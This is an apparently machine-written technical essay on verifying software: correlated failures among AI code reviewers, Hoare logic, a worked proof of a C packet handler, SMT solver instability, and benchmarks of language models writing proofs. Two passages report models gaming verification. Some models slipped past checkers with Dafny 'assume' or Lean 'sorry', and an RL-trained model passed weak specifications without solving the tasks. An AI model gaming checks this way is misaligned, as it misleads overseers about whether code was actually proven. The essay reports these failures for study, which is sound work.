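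Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Twenty-three versions were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the million tests, and six of these never failed.

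But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. The preliminary analysis found that all the shared faults involved programs from both universities, so the students can't just have picked them up from the same teachers. In one shared fault, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer when precision is limited.

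About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If the second explanation is right, the bugs that survive one AI reviewer will tend to be ones that a second would also miss.

The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

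A manufacturer also cannot easily prove that its own versions are independent. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. Independence between reviewers is also hard to measure because a bug that every reviewer misses gets into a test set only if something else finds it. Test sets therefore probably understate how often reviewers miss the same bugs.

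### Shared errors among language models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake appeared in programs written by different companies' agents and in different programming languages. These programs drew the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes a different circle.

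Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, a single bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and the others could easily outvote it. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with twelve models and 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This matters for safety because many dangerous bugs occur in edge cases, such as when the length field in `handle` specifies more bytes than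 the record holds.

AI models also share errors outside programming. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random choice would give 33 per cent. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. If that also holds for code review, better models will miss fewer bugs, but a second model will catch a smaller share of the bugs the first one misses.

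Panels of judges show the cost. Statisticians express the value of `k` correlated judges as a number of independent ones:

```
effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)
```

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between its nine judges' errors, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would never raise that number above about 2.6, because the limit is 1 divided by the correlation. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the correlation was 0.21, and ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Neither study tested code review, where the correlations may be higher or lower.

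### Which remedies reduce shared error

Using models from different makers reduces shared error, but only partly. *When Does a Second Model Help?* reports that two reviews by one model found 64 of 150 known errors, while one review by each of two models found 85. Both models found 35 of those 85. These figures imply that independent reviewers with the same individual scores would have found at least 96. Nogueira and colleagues likewise found that voting among five programs from a single model achieved only 24 per cent of the gain that independence would give. But Kim and colleagues found that, after controlling for other similarities, coming from the same company adds only 2 to 7 percentage points to how often two models share a wrong answer, so most of the overlap remains after a change of supplier.

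Studies of code review disagree about how often different models find the same defects. *AACR-Bench* (2026) found that many valid comments were each made by only one model. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), the models mostly found the same bugs, and adding a second model mainly added false alarms. None of its five models found anything in 19 of 150 samples. A second model is probably worth using where failures are dangerous, but multiplying the two models' miss rates does not reliably estimate the share of defects that both miss.

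A team that accepts only the reports most models agree on also throws away correct reports that only one model made. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an extreme case from outside programming. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a vote among the models was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

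A false claim in the author's description can mislead every reviewer that reads it, so hiding the description removes one cause of shared error. It does not prevent errors in reading the code itself. The models that missed the flaw in Responsive Lightbox were given no assurance from the author, but their analysis of what the code did after the escaping was wrong.

Requiring a failing test reduces only false alarms. It can't reveal a bug that no reviewer has reported, and it may lower recall, since some real bugs are hard to trigger. It does make using several reviewers less work, because a team can keep a report from only one model if the test confirms it.

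The test is reliable only if its expected result is correct. Memory checks can show whether `handle` reads outside the record's buffer. But to show that leaking leftover bytes from inside that buffer is a bug, the test has to use the requirement that `rec_len` equals the number of bytes that arrived. If a model gets that requirement wrong, its test will pass despite the bug.

A different kind of check may be more independent. In Tal and colleagues' study, the analyser found the path traversal flaws that the models missed, but it missed the database flaw that they found. A different tool isn't necessarily better, though. When Neef and colleagues ran the pattern matcher Semgrep on their four plugins, it found none of the known vulnerabilities. *The Specification as Quality Gate* recommends a specification written by people, because it gives reviewers a reference that doesn't come from the models'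 shared training.

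## What it means to prove a property of a program

A specification written by people can guide a reviewer, and if it is precise enough, somebody can also prove that the program meets it. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) set out rules for such proofs, and many current tools still build on them.

### Preconditions, postconditions and Hoare triples

A precondition is a statement that must be true before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition is a statement that should be true when it has finished. A Hoare triple joins the two to the code `C`:

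```
{P} C {Q}
```

The Hoare triple `{P} C {Q}` means that if `P` is true before program `C` starts, and `C` finishes, then `Q` is true afterwards. For example, `{x ≥ 0} x = x + 1 {x ≥ 1}` is true for ordinary whole numbers. Changing the postcondition to `x ≥ 2` makes the triple false, because `x` might start at 0.

The words "and `C` finishes" matter. Hoare's own example divides `x` by `y` through repeated subtraction, using only whole numbers from zero upwards:

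```
r = x;  q = 0;
while (y <= r) { r = r - y;  q = q + 1; }
```

He proved that `x = r + y × q` and `r < y` when the program ends, without assuming any precondition. But if `y` is 0, the loop subtracts zero forever. The triple is still true, because it applies only to runs that finish. This weaker guarantee is called partial correctness. Total correctness also requires that `C` finishes whenever it starts with `P` true.

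Proving that a loop finishes requires a whole number that falls with every pass but can't drop below zero. Dijkstra (1975) called this a variant function in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*. With the precondition `y > 0`, the remainder `r` can serve as the variant. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, can often infer the variant, according to lecture notes from Chalmers, a Swedish university.

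The difference matters for a pump because a partial-correctness proof can show that `handle` never leaks memory even if the function hangs on certain messages.

### Working backwards from the postcondition

A verifier starts at the postcondition and works back through the code, calculating what must be true before each statement for the postcondition to hold at the end. The least demanding condition that guarantees the postcondition is called the weakest precondition. Necula and Lee's code consumers computed their safety predicates in much the same way.

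The weakest precondition of an assignment is the postcondition with the assigned expression substituted for the variable. For example, if `i ≤ n` must hold after `i = i + 1`, the weakest precondition is `i + 1 ≤ n`.

For a conditional, the verifier treats each branch separately. One of Dijkstra's examples, rewritten here in C, sets `m` to the larger of `x` and `y`:

```c
if (x >= y) { m = x; } else { m = y; }
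```

The postcondition is that `m ≥ x`, that `m ≥ y`, and that `m` equals one of the two. Substituting `x` for `m` reduces all this to `x ≥ y`, and substituting `y` reduces it to `y ≥ x`. The weakest precondition of the whole statement is therefore:

```
(if x ≥ y then x ≥ y)  and  (if x < y then y ≥ x)
```

This is always true, so the code is correct for every `x` and `y`. If the programmer had typed `<=` instead of `>=`, the first half would be "if x ≤ y then x ≥ y", which is false when `x` is 1 and `y` is 2.

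Loops are harder because the verifier doesn't know how many passes there will be. As Torlak (2018), in *Reasoning about Programs II*, explains, there is in general no way to calculate a loop's weakest precondition from the postcondition by rules like these. Somebody has to supply a loop invariant, and the verifier then generates three formulas:

- **Entry:** the invariant is true when the loop starts.
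- **Preservation:** if the invariant and the loop's condition are true before a pass, the invariant is true after it.
- **Exit:** if the invariant is true and the loop's condition is false, the postcondition follows.

Formulas like these are called verification conditions. They contain only logic and arithmetic, so an SMT solver can work on them without having to interpret program code. The verifier negates each condition and has the solver look for values that make the negation true. If the solver proves that no such values exist, it returns "unsat", for unsatisfiable, and the condition holds for every input. If it finds some, they are a counterexample.

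These formulas can be long. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a short loop that finds an upper bound for a list of numbers. The preservation formula takes 27 lines in simplified form but about 6,000 in full, because Verus, the Rust verifier the loop is written for, adds general facts about lists and other standard structures.

### A proof of the repaired handler

The version of `handle` below copies the payload in a loop instead of calling `memcpy`, so that the proof can cover every step. It also has a new parameter, `cap`, the number of bytes `reply` can hold.

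```c
size_t handle(const uint8_t *rec, size_t rec_len,
              uint8_t *reply, size_t cap)
{
    if (rec_len < 3) { return 0; }            /* header incomplete */
    size_t n = ((size_t)rec[1] << 8) | rec[2];
    if (n > rec_len - 3) { return 0; }        /* stated length too large */
    if (3 + n > cap) { return 0; }            /* reply would not fit */
    reply[0] = rec[0];
    reply[1] = rec[1];
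    reply[2] = rec[2];
    size_t i = 0;
    while (i < n) {
        reply[3 + i] = rec[3 + i];
        i = i + 1;
    }
    return 3 + i;                             /* size of the reply */
}
```

The earlier repair compared `n + 3` with `rec_len`, which is safe on a 32-bit machine. But some small controllers store sizes in 16 bits, where 65,535 + 3 wraps round to 2, so a record with the maximum stated length would pass the check. Comparing `n` with `rec_len - 3` avoids this overflow.

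The precondition is that `rec` points to `rec_len` readable bytes, that `reply` points to `cap` writable bytes, and that the two areas don't overlap. If they overlapped, writing the reply could change payload bytes that the loop hadn't copied yet. The postcondition is that the function returns either 0 or `3 + n`, and that in the second case the `n` payload bytes in `reply` match those in `rec`.

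To cover memory safety as well, the verifier puts an assertion before every memory access. For example, it asserts `3 + i < rec_len` before the read in the loop. The backward rule for assertions in the Chalmers notes adds the asserted statement to whatever else must be true at that point.

The loop invariant is:

```
0 ≤ i ≤ n   and   reply[3 + j] = rec[3 + j] for every j from 0 to i − 1
```

In words, `i` is between 0 and `n`, and the function has copied the first `i` payload bytes. The whole proof then consists of these steps:

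| To be proved | Reason |
|---|---|
| The header reads and writes are in bounds | They use positions 0 to 2, `rec_len` is at least 3, and `cap` is at least `3 + n` |
| `rec_len - 3` and `3 + n` don't wrap round | `rec_len` is at least 3, and `3 + n` is at most `rec_len` |
| The invariant is true on entry | `i` is 0, so there are no copied bytes to compare |
| The read of `rec[3 + i]` is inside the record | `i < n` and `n ≤ rec_len − 3`, so `3 + i < rec_len` |
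| The write to `reply[3 + i]` is inside the reply | `i < n` and `3 + n ≤ cap`, so `3 + i < cap` |
| Each pass preserves the invariant | The pass copies payload byte `i`, and `i < n` means that `i + 1 ≤ n` |
| The postcondition holds at the end | The loop stops when `i ≥ n`, and the invariant gives `i ≤ n`, so `i = n` |
| The loop finishes | `n − i` falls by one with each pass and never drops below zero |

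The original function broke the property in the fourth row. To prove the property, the solver takes the facts `i < n` and `n ≤ rec_len − 3`, adds the negated goal `3 + i ≥ rec_len`, and looks for values that satisfy all three. Together they give `rec_len ≤ 3 + i < 3 + n ≤ rec_len`, which would make `rec_len` smaller than itself, so no values satisfy all three and the solver returns "unsat".

The proof assumes the precondition, which the caller must satisfy. If the same tool verifies the rest of the program, it checks the precondition at every call, so the proof of a caller that specifies 8 readable bytes but supplies 5 will fail.

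### What happens without the first check

A programmer might delete the test `rec_len < 3` in the belief that the next comparison already rejects short records. The proof then fails at the read of `rec[2]`, since the record may have no such byte. It also fails at the payload read, for a less obvious reason. Sizes in C are unsigned, which means that they can't be negative, and on a 32-bit machine a subtraction that goes below zero wraps round to the top of the range. For the payload read, a solver might return this counterexample:

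```
rec_len = 2     n = 1     i = 0     cap = 4
rec_len − 3  =  4,294,967,295
```

Since 1 is not greater than 4,294,967,295, the record passes, and the function reads `rec[3]` from a two-byte record. Because `n` cannot exceed 65,535, the comparison never rejects a record of 0, 1 or 2 bytes. An attacker can exploit this by sending a type byte followed by 255, which becomes the high byte of the length and makes `n` at least 65,280. The function takes the low byte from whatever comes next in memory and returns `n` bytes if `reply` has room.

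A solver finds this only if its formulas use the machine's arithmetic. In ordinary arithmetic, 2 − 3 is −1, every `n` is greater than that, and the comparison appears to reject all short records. Hoare described three ways a computer might handle a result that is too large: stop, keep the largest value, or wrap round. He pointed out that a proof based on one of these may not hold on a machine that uses another.

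Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *ALGOVERI* that Dafny programs often use unbounded integers, while Verus enforces fixed-width ones. Someone who modelled the C function with Dafny's unbounded integers could therefore prove that the payload reads are safe even without the first check. Verus would instead report that the subtraction might go below zero.

### Four techniques compared

SMT-based verification is one of four main techniques for proving that every execution of a program, or every execution up to a limit, has some property.

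| Technique | What a positive result guarantees | Labour it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sound static analysis | No execution contains certain kinds of error, such as a read outside an array | Setting up the tool and investigating false alarms |
| Bounded model checking | No execution up to a stated length breaks the property | Writing the property and choosing the limit |
| SMT-based verifiers, such as Dafny, Verus and SPARK | Every execution that meets the precondition meets the specification | Writing preconditions, postconditions, loop invariants and hints |
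| Proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle | The stated theorem is true, which may concern one function or a whole system | Writing the proof, with help from automation |

A sound analyser needs no hand-written invariants because it approximates the program's behaviour. A simple one keeps a range for each variable. In the repaired `handle`, it computes that `rec_len` is between 3 and 4,294,967,295 and `n` is between 0 and 65,535. Those ranges allow a 3-byte record with `n` at 65,535, so the tool raises a false alarm at the payload read. A more precise analyser also tracks the differences between pairs of variables. It computes that `rec_len` is at least `n + 3` and raises no alarm.

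Bounded model checkers build finite models of programs and prove that they can't reach an error state (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026, *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*). With a limit of ten passes, the tool in effect writes out the loop body ten times and gives the solver a formula without loops, so nobody has to find an invariant. For `handle`, the result covers payloads of up to ten bytes. A 3-byte record that states a payload of one byte triggers the original bug in a single pass, so even a very low limit would reveal it.

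Sometimes the check can cover every pass the loop can make. If `reply` held only 64 bytes, the loop could make at most 61 passes, and checking all 61 would be a complete proof of memory safety. Holzmann's rule that every loop must have a fixed upper limit therefore makes this technique much more useful, although with a limit as high as 65,535 passes, the formula may be too large for the solver.

An SMT-based verifier has no such limit, and it needs fairly little help with simple code. The Dafny project's blog describes a test on 326 programs from GitHub, most of which came with hints such as invariants and assertions. With all the hints removed, Dafny still verified about three-quarters of the programs, and only 83 failed. Many of these programs were probably small, and a large system would need more hints.

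Proof assistants require the most work. According to the same blog, the proofs for CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, have eight times as many lines as the compiler. But proof assistants can prove properties that need real mathematics. A talk on Lean's website mentions a proof about software that adds random noise to protect personal data. The proof uses Fourier analysis.

The labour gap may be narrowing. Lean now has built-in automation modelled on SMT solvers, and several tools generate verification conditions inside it. One of these, Velvet, used to run about three times slower than Dafny. After Lean's developers rebuilt the underlying framework, it was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks, though these are the developers' own preliminary results.

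An SMT-based verifier seems the best choice for `handle`. The function needs only one invariant, and the proof covers the copied contents as well as memory safety. A company with a million lines of old C would do better to start with a sound analyser, because writing contracts for all of it could take years.

### Why a failed proof may not mean a bug

When a proof fails, the code may be wrong, the specification may be wrong, or the verifier may need more help. *Robustness Testing of Intermediate Verifiers (2018)* considers missing information, such as annotations, a more common cause than an incorrect program.

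The Dafny blog gives an example in which the code and specification are both correct. The method finds the square root of `N`, rounded down, by increasing `r` from zero while `(r + 1)²` is at most `N`. The postcondition is `r² ≤ N < (r + 1)²`. Dafny can prove that `N < (r + 1)²`, because the loop stops only when that is true. It can't prove that `r² ≤ N`, because without an invariant it has no other information about `r` after the loop. Adding `r * r <= N` as an invariant completes the proof.

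A weak invariant can produce a false counterexample. If the invariant for `handle` left out `i ≤ n`, the solver could return `i = 7` and `n = 5` at the end of the loop, and the function would then return 10 instead of 8. No real run reaches that state, because `i` rises by one at a time and the loop stops at 5. But the solver checks only the formulas, which would not exclude that state. An engineer should therefore run the program on a counterexample's input before treating the counterexample as a bug.

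A solver can also run out of time on a condition that is true. Each yes-or-no choice in a formula can double the number of cases, so solvers rely on rules of thumb about what to try next. Formulas that multiply unknown whole numbers, as in `r * r`, are harder still, because no algorithm can decide all of them. This limit is related to the one Rice's theorem sets for analysers.

Statements about "every j" are also difficult because the solver has to choose which values of `j` to try, and there may be infinitely many. Verifiers guide this choice by attaching patterns to the statements. For example, a pattern might let the solver apply the copying part of the invariant to a particular `j` only when an expression like `reply[3 + j]` already appears in the formula. If the pattern is too narrow, the solver never uses the fact it needs, and if it is too broad, the solver generates too many useless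 facts. Programmers often fix a failed proof by adding an assertion that contains an expression matching the pattern.

Shah and colleagues measured how often solvers fail to prove conditions that are almost certainly true. They used 4,086 formulas that the solver Z3 had already verified in Verus projects. Another leading solver, cvc5, proved 90.5 per cent of them within ten seconds and 95.3 per cent within a minute. Alt-Ergo proved 82.8 per cent within a minute. Even Z3 proved only 82.7 per cent within ten seconds when it also had to write out its proofs.

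### Why small edits break proofs

Heuristics also make proofs brittle. A change that doesn't affect a formula's meaning can still alter the order in which the solver tries things, turning a quick success into a timeout. The 2018 robustness study describes a small program that passes or fails depending on the order of two unrelated declarations.

Evans and colleagues measured how the order of assertions in a formula affects solvers by shuffling only the order and running each version through Z3 and cvc5. They called a formula unstable if its running times varied by at least as much as their average, or if the solver finished on some versions but not on others. Between 0 and 9 per cent of randomly chosen formulas were unstable, depending on the solver and the source. Among formulas chosen because at least one solver had timed out on them, the share reached 29 per cent for Z3 on problems from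 bounded model checking. Some formulas took nearly sixteen minutes in their original order but almost no time in the best one.

Proof stability also seems to depend on the choice of verifier. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification (2025)* reports that Verus proofs tend to be more stable than those of similar tools. Giving the solver more background facts made Verus proofs slightly less stable in most of the four projects tested.

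Proofs written in a proof assistant can also break after small changes. *QED at Large (2020)*, a survey of verified software, explains that Rocq can automatically name the assumptions in a proof. A small change to the theorem may change those names, and any later step that refers to an old name then fails. This failure is easier to diagnose than a timeout.

A proof can break even when nobody edits the program. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes SPARK routines for copying memory that Ochem had proved seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the newest prover used different heuristics and could no longer prove it. Ochem, whose company AdaCore sells SPARK tools, expected the repair to take him several days, but an AI agent finished it in about an hour. A manufacturer can prevent this by keeping its prover's version fixed, which tool qualification already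 requires, but edits to the program will still break some proofs.

Brittle proofs make verification more laborious but no less safe, because a broken proof causes the recipient to reject good code rather than accept bad code. The extra work is still a serious problem, since engineers who expect a harmless edit to take days will avoid either the edit or the proof.

### Searching for a proof and checking one

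Hoare's proof for the division program has twelve numbered lines. The rule that justifies each line appears beside it, along with the earlier lines that the rule uses. To check a line that relies on the assignment rule, one substitutes an expression for a variable and compares the result with the line as written. Hoare observed that such a check depends only on the form of the text. It requires no understanding of division, so a short program can do it.

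Writing the proof was harder, because somebody had to think of the invariant `x = r + y × q`. Dijkstra regarded finding invariants and variants as the part of programming a loop that needs invention.

The recipient doesn't have to trust whoever supplies the invariant. Suppose a model proposes one for `handle`. If the invariant is false, it will fail on entry or after some pass. If it is true but too weak, some other condition will fail, such as the one for the end of the loop. No choice of invariant can make a false property pass, so the recipient only has to read the precondition and the postcondition.

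However, the author must not be able to skip the check. Dafny's `assume` command makes the verifier accept a statement without proof, and Lean's `sorry` placeholder stands in for a missing proof. People use both while a proof is unfinished. Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes exploited them to get past the verifier. The recipient has to reject any submission that contains such shortcuts, which a tool can do automatically.

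Someone who relies on Dafny normally trusts the solver's answer of "unsat", which means that no counterexample exists. Shah and colleagues count 519,367 lines of code in the solver Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5, and other researchers have found bugs in such solvers. Shah and colleagues' own solver, Sundance, has 13,612 lines and writes a proof for every "unsat" it returns. The proof records each logical step and each fact about arithmetic or equality that the solver used. Separate checkers can confirm these, so the user has to trust the checkers but not the solver.

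Lean has this separation built in. Its automation can be as complicated as its developers like, because it has to produce an ordinary proof for the small kernel to check. The cross-check de Moura proposes is already possible, because people have written independent kernels in Rust and in Lean itself.

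## How language models write proofs

Because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs, most systems that use language models to write proofs have the model generate a candidate proof and repeatedly revise it using the checker's error messages.

### The loop of proposal and repair

Suppose that people have fixed the code of `handle` and its specification, and a model only has to find the loop invariant. In Dafny, the loop might run like this:

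1. The model proposes `0 ≤ i ≤ n`. Dafny proves that every read and write is in bounds, but reports that the postcondition might not hold, because the invariant doesn't mention the copied bytes.
2. The model adds that `reply[3 + j] = rec[3 + j]` for every `j` from 0 to `i`. Dafny reports that the invariant might be false on entry. When `i` is 0, it already requires one payload byte to match, and the loop hasn't copied any yet.
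3. The model ends the range at `i − 1` instead. Dafny proves every condition, and the process stops.

If the model also writes the code, it can change the code to make the proof easier. Either way, the operator usually limits the number of rounds.

In a proof assistant, the model writes tactics, which are commands that simplify a goal or split it into smaller ones. If the tactics don't finish the proof, the system prints the open goal along with the known facts:

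```
i < n
n ≤ rec_len − 3
⊢ 3 + i < rec_len
```

The goal follows the symbol `⊢`. A model given this goal needs only one more tactic, such as Lean's `omega`, which proves simple facts about whole numbers. A counterexample is also useful because it gives the model a case to fix. A solver timeout is the least useful response because it leaves open whether the claim is false or just hard to prove.

The feedback helps some models more than others. Zhao and colleagues gave models 15 rounds of repair on difficult algorithms. Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its success rate in Dafny, but the open model GPT-OSS-120B gained very little after about the third round. With the same total number of attempts, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well by starting afresh each time as by repairing its earlier work.

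### Splitting a proof into lemmas

Repairing a long proof as a single piece is difficult. An agent can instead state intermediate results, or lemmas, and leave a placeholder where each lemma's proof should go. If the verifier accepts the main proof with the placeholders in place, the lemmas are sufficient, and the agent can work on each one separately. It can split a difficult lemma in the same way. The proof is complete only when no placeholder remains.

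*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) tested an agent of this type in Lean. On a pilot set of tasks, direct repair solved 46.2 per cent, and the full system solved 69.2 per cent with the same underlying model. The full system also included a component that revised failed proofs, so splitting may not account for the whole gain. Early results on tasks from a real cryptography library were weak.

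In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 published algorithms, mostly about graphs. The resulting Dafny code has more than 74,000 lines and over 2,300 lemmas. Getting from the first specification to a verified program took between one day and about four months, including long periods when work had stalled.

Lemmas also help the solver, because it can prove each one without considering all the facts in the main program. The solver timed out 36 times on the main routine of the Lengauer–Tarjan graph algorithm. The agent then hid the definitions from the solver and used lemmas to supply only the facts each step needed. This eliminated the timeouts and reduced the solver's work by about 93 per cent.

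The agent also tested its invariants on random inputs before trying to prove them, which can save a lot of effort. In seven cases where a proof kept failing after every other remedy, testing showed that the statement was false.

People still approved every specification. Early in the project they also often suggested proof techniques, but by the end they mainly monitored progress. For Edmonds' blossom algorithm, which pairs up points in a graph, the human only chose the problem and watched. The proof was ready within a day, though the agent could draw on an earlier Isabelle proof of the same algorithm. Wesselink and colleagues caution that the models had probably seen all these well-known algorithms in training, so an unpublished pump controller might be harder to verify.

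### Training on the checker's verdict

Developers can also use a proof checker to train a model to write better proofs. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends on whether the checker accepts the proof, nobody has to grade the attempts by hand.

Tan trained open models on Dafny tasks with group relative policy optimisation and related methods. The basic method compares several attempts at the same task:

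```
advantage = (score − group's mean score) / group's standard deviation
```

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, and the verifier accepts two. If an accepted attempt scores 1 and a rejected one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Dividing each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives the accepted attempts an advantage of about 1.7 and the rejected ones about −0.6, so training makes the model more likely to write programs like the accepted ones. If all eight fail, every score equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the task. The training tasks must therefore include some that the model can already solve occasionally.

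In Tan's first experiment, the share of programs that passed verification rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, but the model had learned to exploit weak specifications by writing programs that passed without solving the intended problem. The score measures only whether the verifier accepts a program, so training reinforces these exploits as readily as real proofs. After Tan removed the tasks that could be exploited this way and let the model see the verifier's errors during training, the pass rate rose from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent. This smaller gain is much better evidence that the model had improved.

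### Benchmark results

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) presents the largest benchmark, with 12,504 formal specifications, of which 10,868 passed quality checks. "Vericoding" means writing code and a proof from a formal specification. Each model normally had five attempts per task and saw the verifier's errors after each failure.

| Language | Tasks scored | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
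|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 82% | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 2,166 | 44% | 31% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 2,361 | 27% | 18% (GPT-5) |

The often-quoted figures of 82, 44 and 27 per cent therefore overstate what any one model could do. The Lean figures also leave out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, which Bursuc and colleagues scored separately. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code, and longer solutions were more likely to fail. Adding a description of the task in ordinary language didn't significantly help.

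Even then, models were improving quickly. On an older benchmark, in which models add the missing annotations to existing Dafny programs, the best single score rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent with Claude Opus 4.1.

VERINA, a benchmark of 189 Lean tasks, tests models separately on writing code, specifications and proofs. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 72.6 per cent on code, 52.3 per cent on specifications and 4.9 per cent on proofs. Developers of specialised provers have since reported far higher proof scores. In *Aleph Prover Tops Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026), Logical Intelligence claims 100 per cent for its own system and gives 96.8 per cent for Aristotle, made by its competitor Harmonic. Both figures come from vendors. Logical Intelligence says that VERINA's creators confirmed its result, but the benchmark has no public leaderboard.

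A perfect score is a little surprising because, according to Zhao and colleagues, Harmonic reported errors in 10 per cent of VERINA's specifications. If an error makes a specification impossible to meet, no correct proof exists. Logical Intelligence may have used a corrected version, or the errors may only have made the specifications too weak and so easier to satisfy. In either case, VERINA can no longer distinguish the best provers.

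AlgoVeri, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, is harder. It has 77 textbook algorithms, such as those for finding shortest paths or keeping a search tree balanced, whose proofs depend on properties of a whole data structure. Experts wrote equivalent specifications in all three languages. After verification, a language model judged whether each program implemented the requested algorithm.

| Language | GPT-5.3 Codex: verified | GPT-5.3 Codex: also passed the judge | Gemini 3 Flash: verified | Gemini 3 Flash: also passed the judge |
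|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 49% | 43% | 56% | 40% |
| Verus | 14% | 12% | 26% | 25% |
| Lean | 23% | 12% | 9% | 8% |

GPT-5.3 Codex had 8 rounds and Gemini 3 Flash had 15. Both did worst on graph algorithms and advanced data structures. These scores probably understate what newer models can do. Wesselink and colleagues' agent verified two of AlgoVeri's graph algorithms, Bellman–Ford and Edmonds–Karp, although it had human supervision and far more time.

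### Why the languages differ

The differences between languages in the vericoding benchmark could have come from the tasks, since the three languages had different sets of problems and models had translated many of the specifications. AlgoVeri removes most of the differences between tasks, and models still get much better results in Dafny.

Dafny is easier for models than Verus partly because it lets programs ignore details such as overflow and memory management. In Verus, the model must handle overflow and Rust's rules about which part of a program may use a piece of memory, so some of Dafny's lead comes from proving less. Models have also seen less Verus code in training. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash fixed most of its syntax and type errors in Dafny within a few rounds, but was still making them in Verus after 15 rounds.

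In Lean, the model must write many proof steps that a solver would find in Dafny or Verus. Gemini 3 Flash often cited lemmas that don't exist and struggled to apply real ones. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models have mostly learned Lean from mathematics, not from proofs about programs. Their experiment also let models inspect the proof state only five times, while a person writing Lean sees it constantly.

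A proof assistant's detailed feedback can sometimes outweigh these disadvantages. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) gave an agent 30 minutes to build the same processor interpreter in Rocq and in Dafny. The agent finished the Rocq version, but in Dafny the solver kept timing out without indicating the cause, and the agent tried one idea after another without success. Fang and Xiong conclude that Rocq suits such agents better, but they ran each version only once. Wesselink and colleagues' agent completed much larger proofs in Dafny, helped by tools that identified which conditions were taking up the solver's time.

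### Three systems and what they proved

Fang and Xiong's interpreter runs programs written for RISC-V, an open set of processor instructions. Their agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, worked from the official description of 47 instructions. Without human help, it wrote the specifications, functions and proofs in 1,859 lines of Rocq. A separate tool then translated the functions into 2,848 lines of C++. The agent also wrote 88 lines of ordinary C++ for input, output and similar tasks.

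Rocq checked properties of each instruction and of the whole interpreter. For one jump instruction, the proofs show that the program continues at the right address, saves the correct return address and does not change memory. Other proofs show that the interpreter always has 32 registers and that register 0 always reads as zero. An interpreter that ignored every instruction would also satisfy these two properties, so the proofs about individual instructions matter more.

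Nobody proved that the translation to C++ was correct, and nobody verified the 88 lines around it. The agent also chose the properties, and no person reviewed them. The finished program passed 265 tests that a model wrote, and 12 hours of fuzzing caused no crashes. But a fuzzer that looks for crashes won't detect an instruction that computes the wrong number without crashing.

Many manufacturers can't easily switch to Rocq or Dafny. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (Wei, Zhu et al., 2026) describes Forge, which lets the language model write Java. Forge extracts models of the program's behaviour from the Java and checks them with three tools. Dafny checks individual functions against their contracts, FDR4 checks how the whole system behaves over time, and Isabelle checks that the system can't get stuck and that certain properties always hold. Forge links each failure to a numbered requirement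 and sends it back to the language model as an instruction for the next attempt.

Wei and colleagues tested Forge on controllers for a ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks, each about 220 to 620 lines of Java. All 15 runs ended with every check passed. None of the 30 single attempts without feedback passed every check, nor did any run in which the model received only compiler errors. A blog post also titled *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* reports that the successful runs took two or three rounds and less than 12 minutes each.

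The proofs are about the extracted models, not the Java itself. If the extraction dropped a branch that contained a bug, the resulting model could still pass all three tools. Forge allows only a restricted form of Java to make extraction reliable. People also had to write the detailed requirements, 81 of them for the chemical detector.

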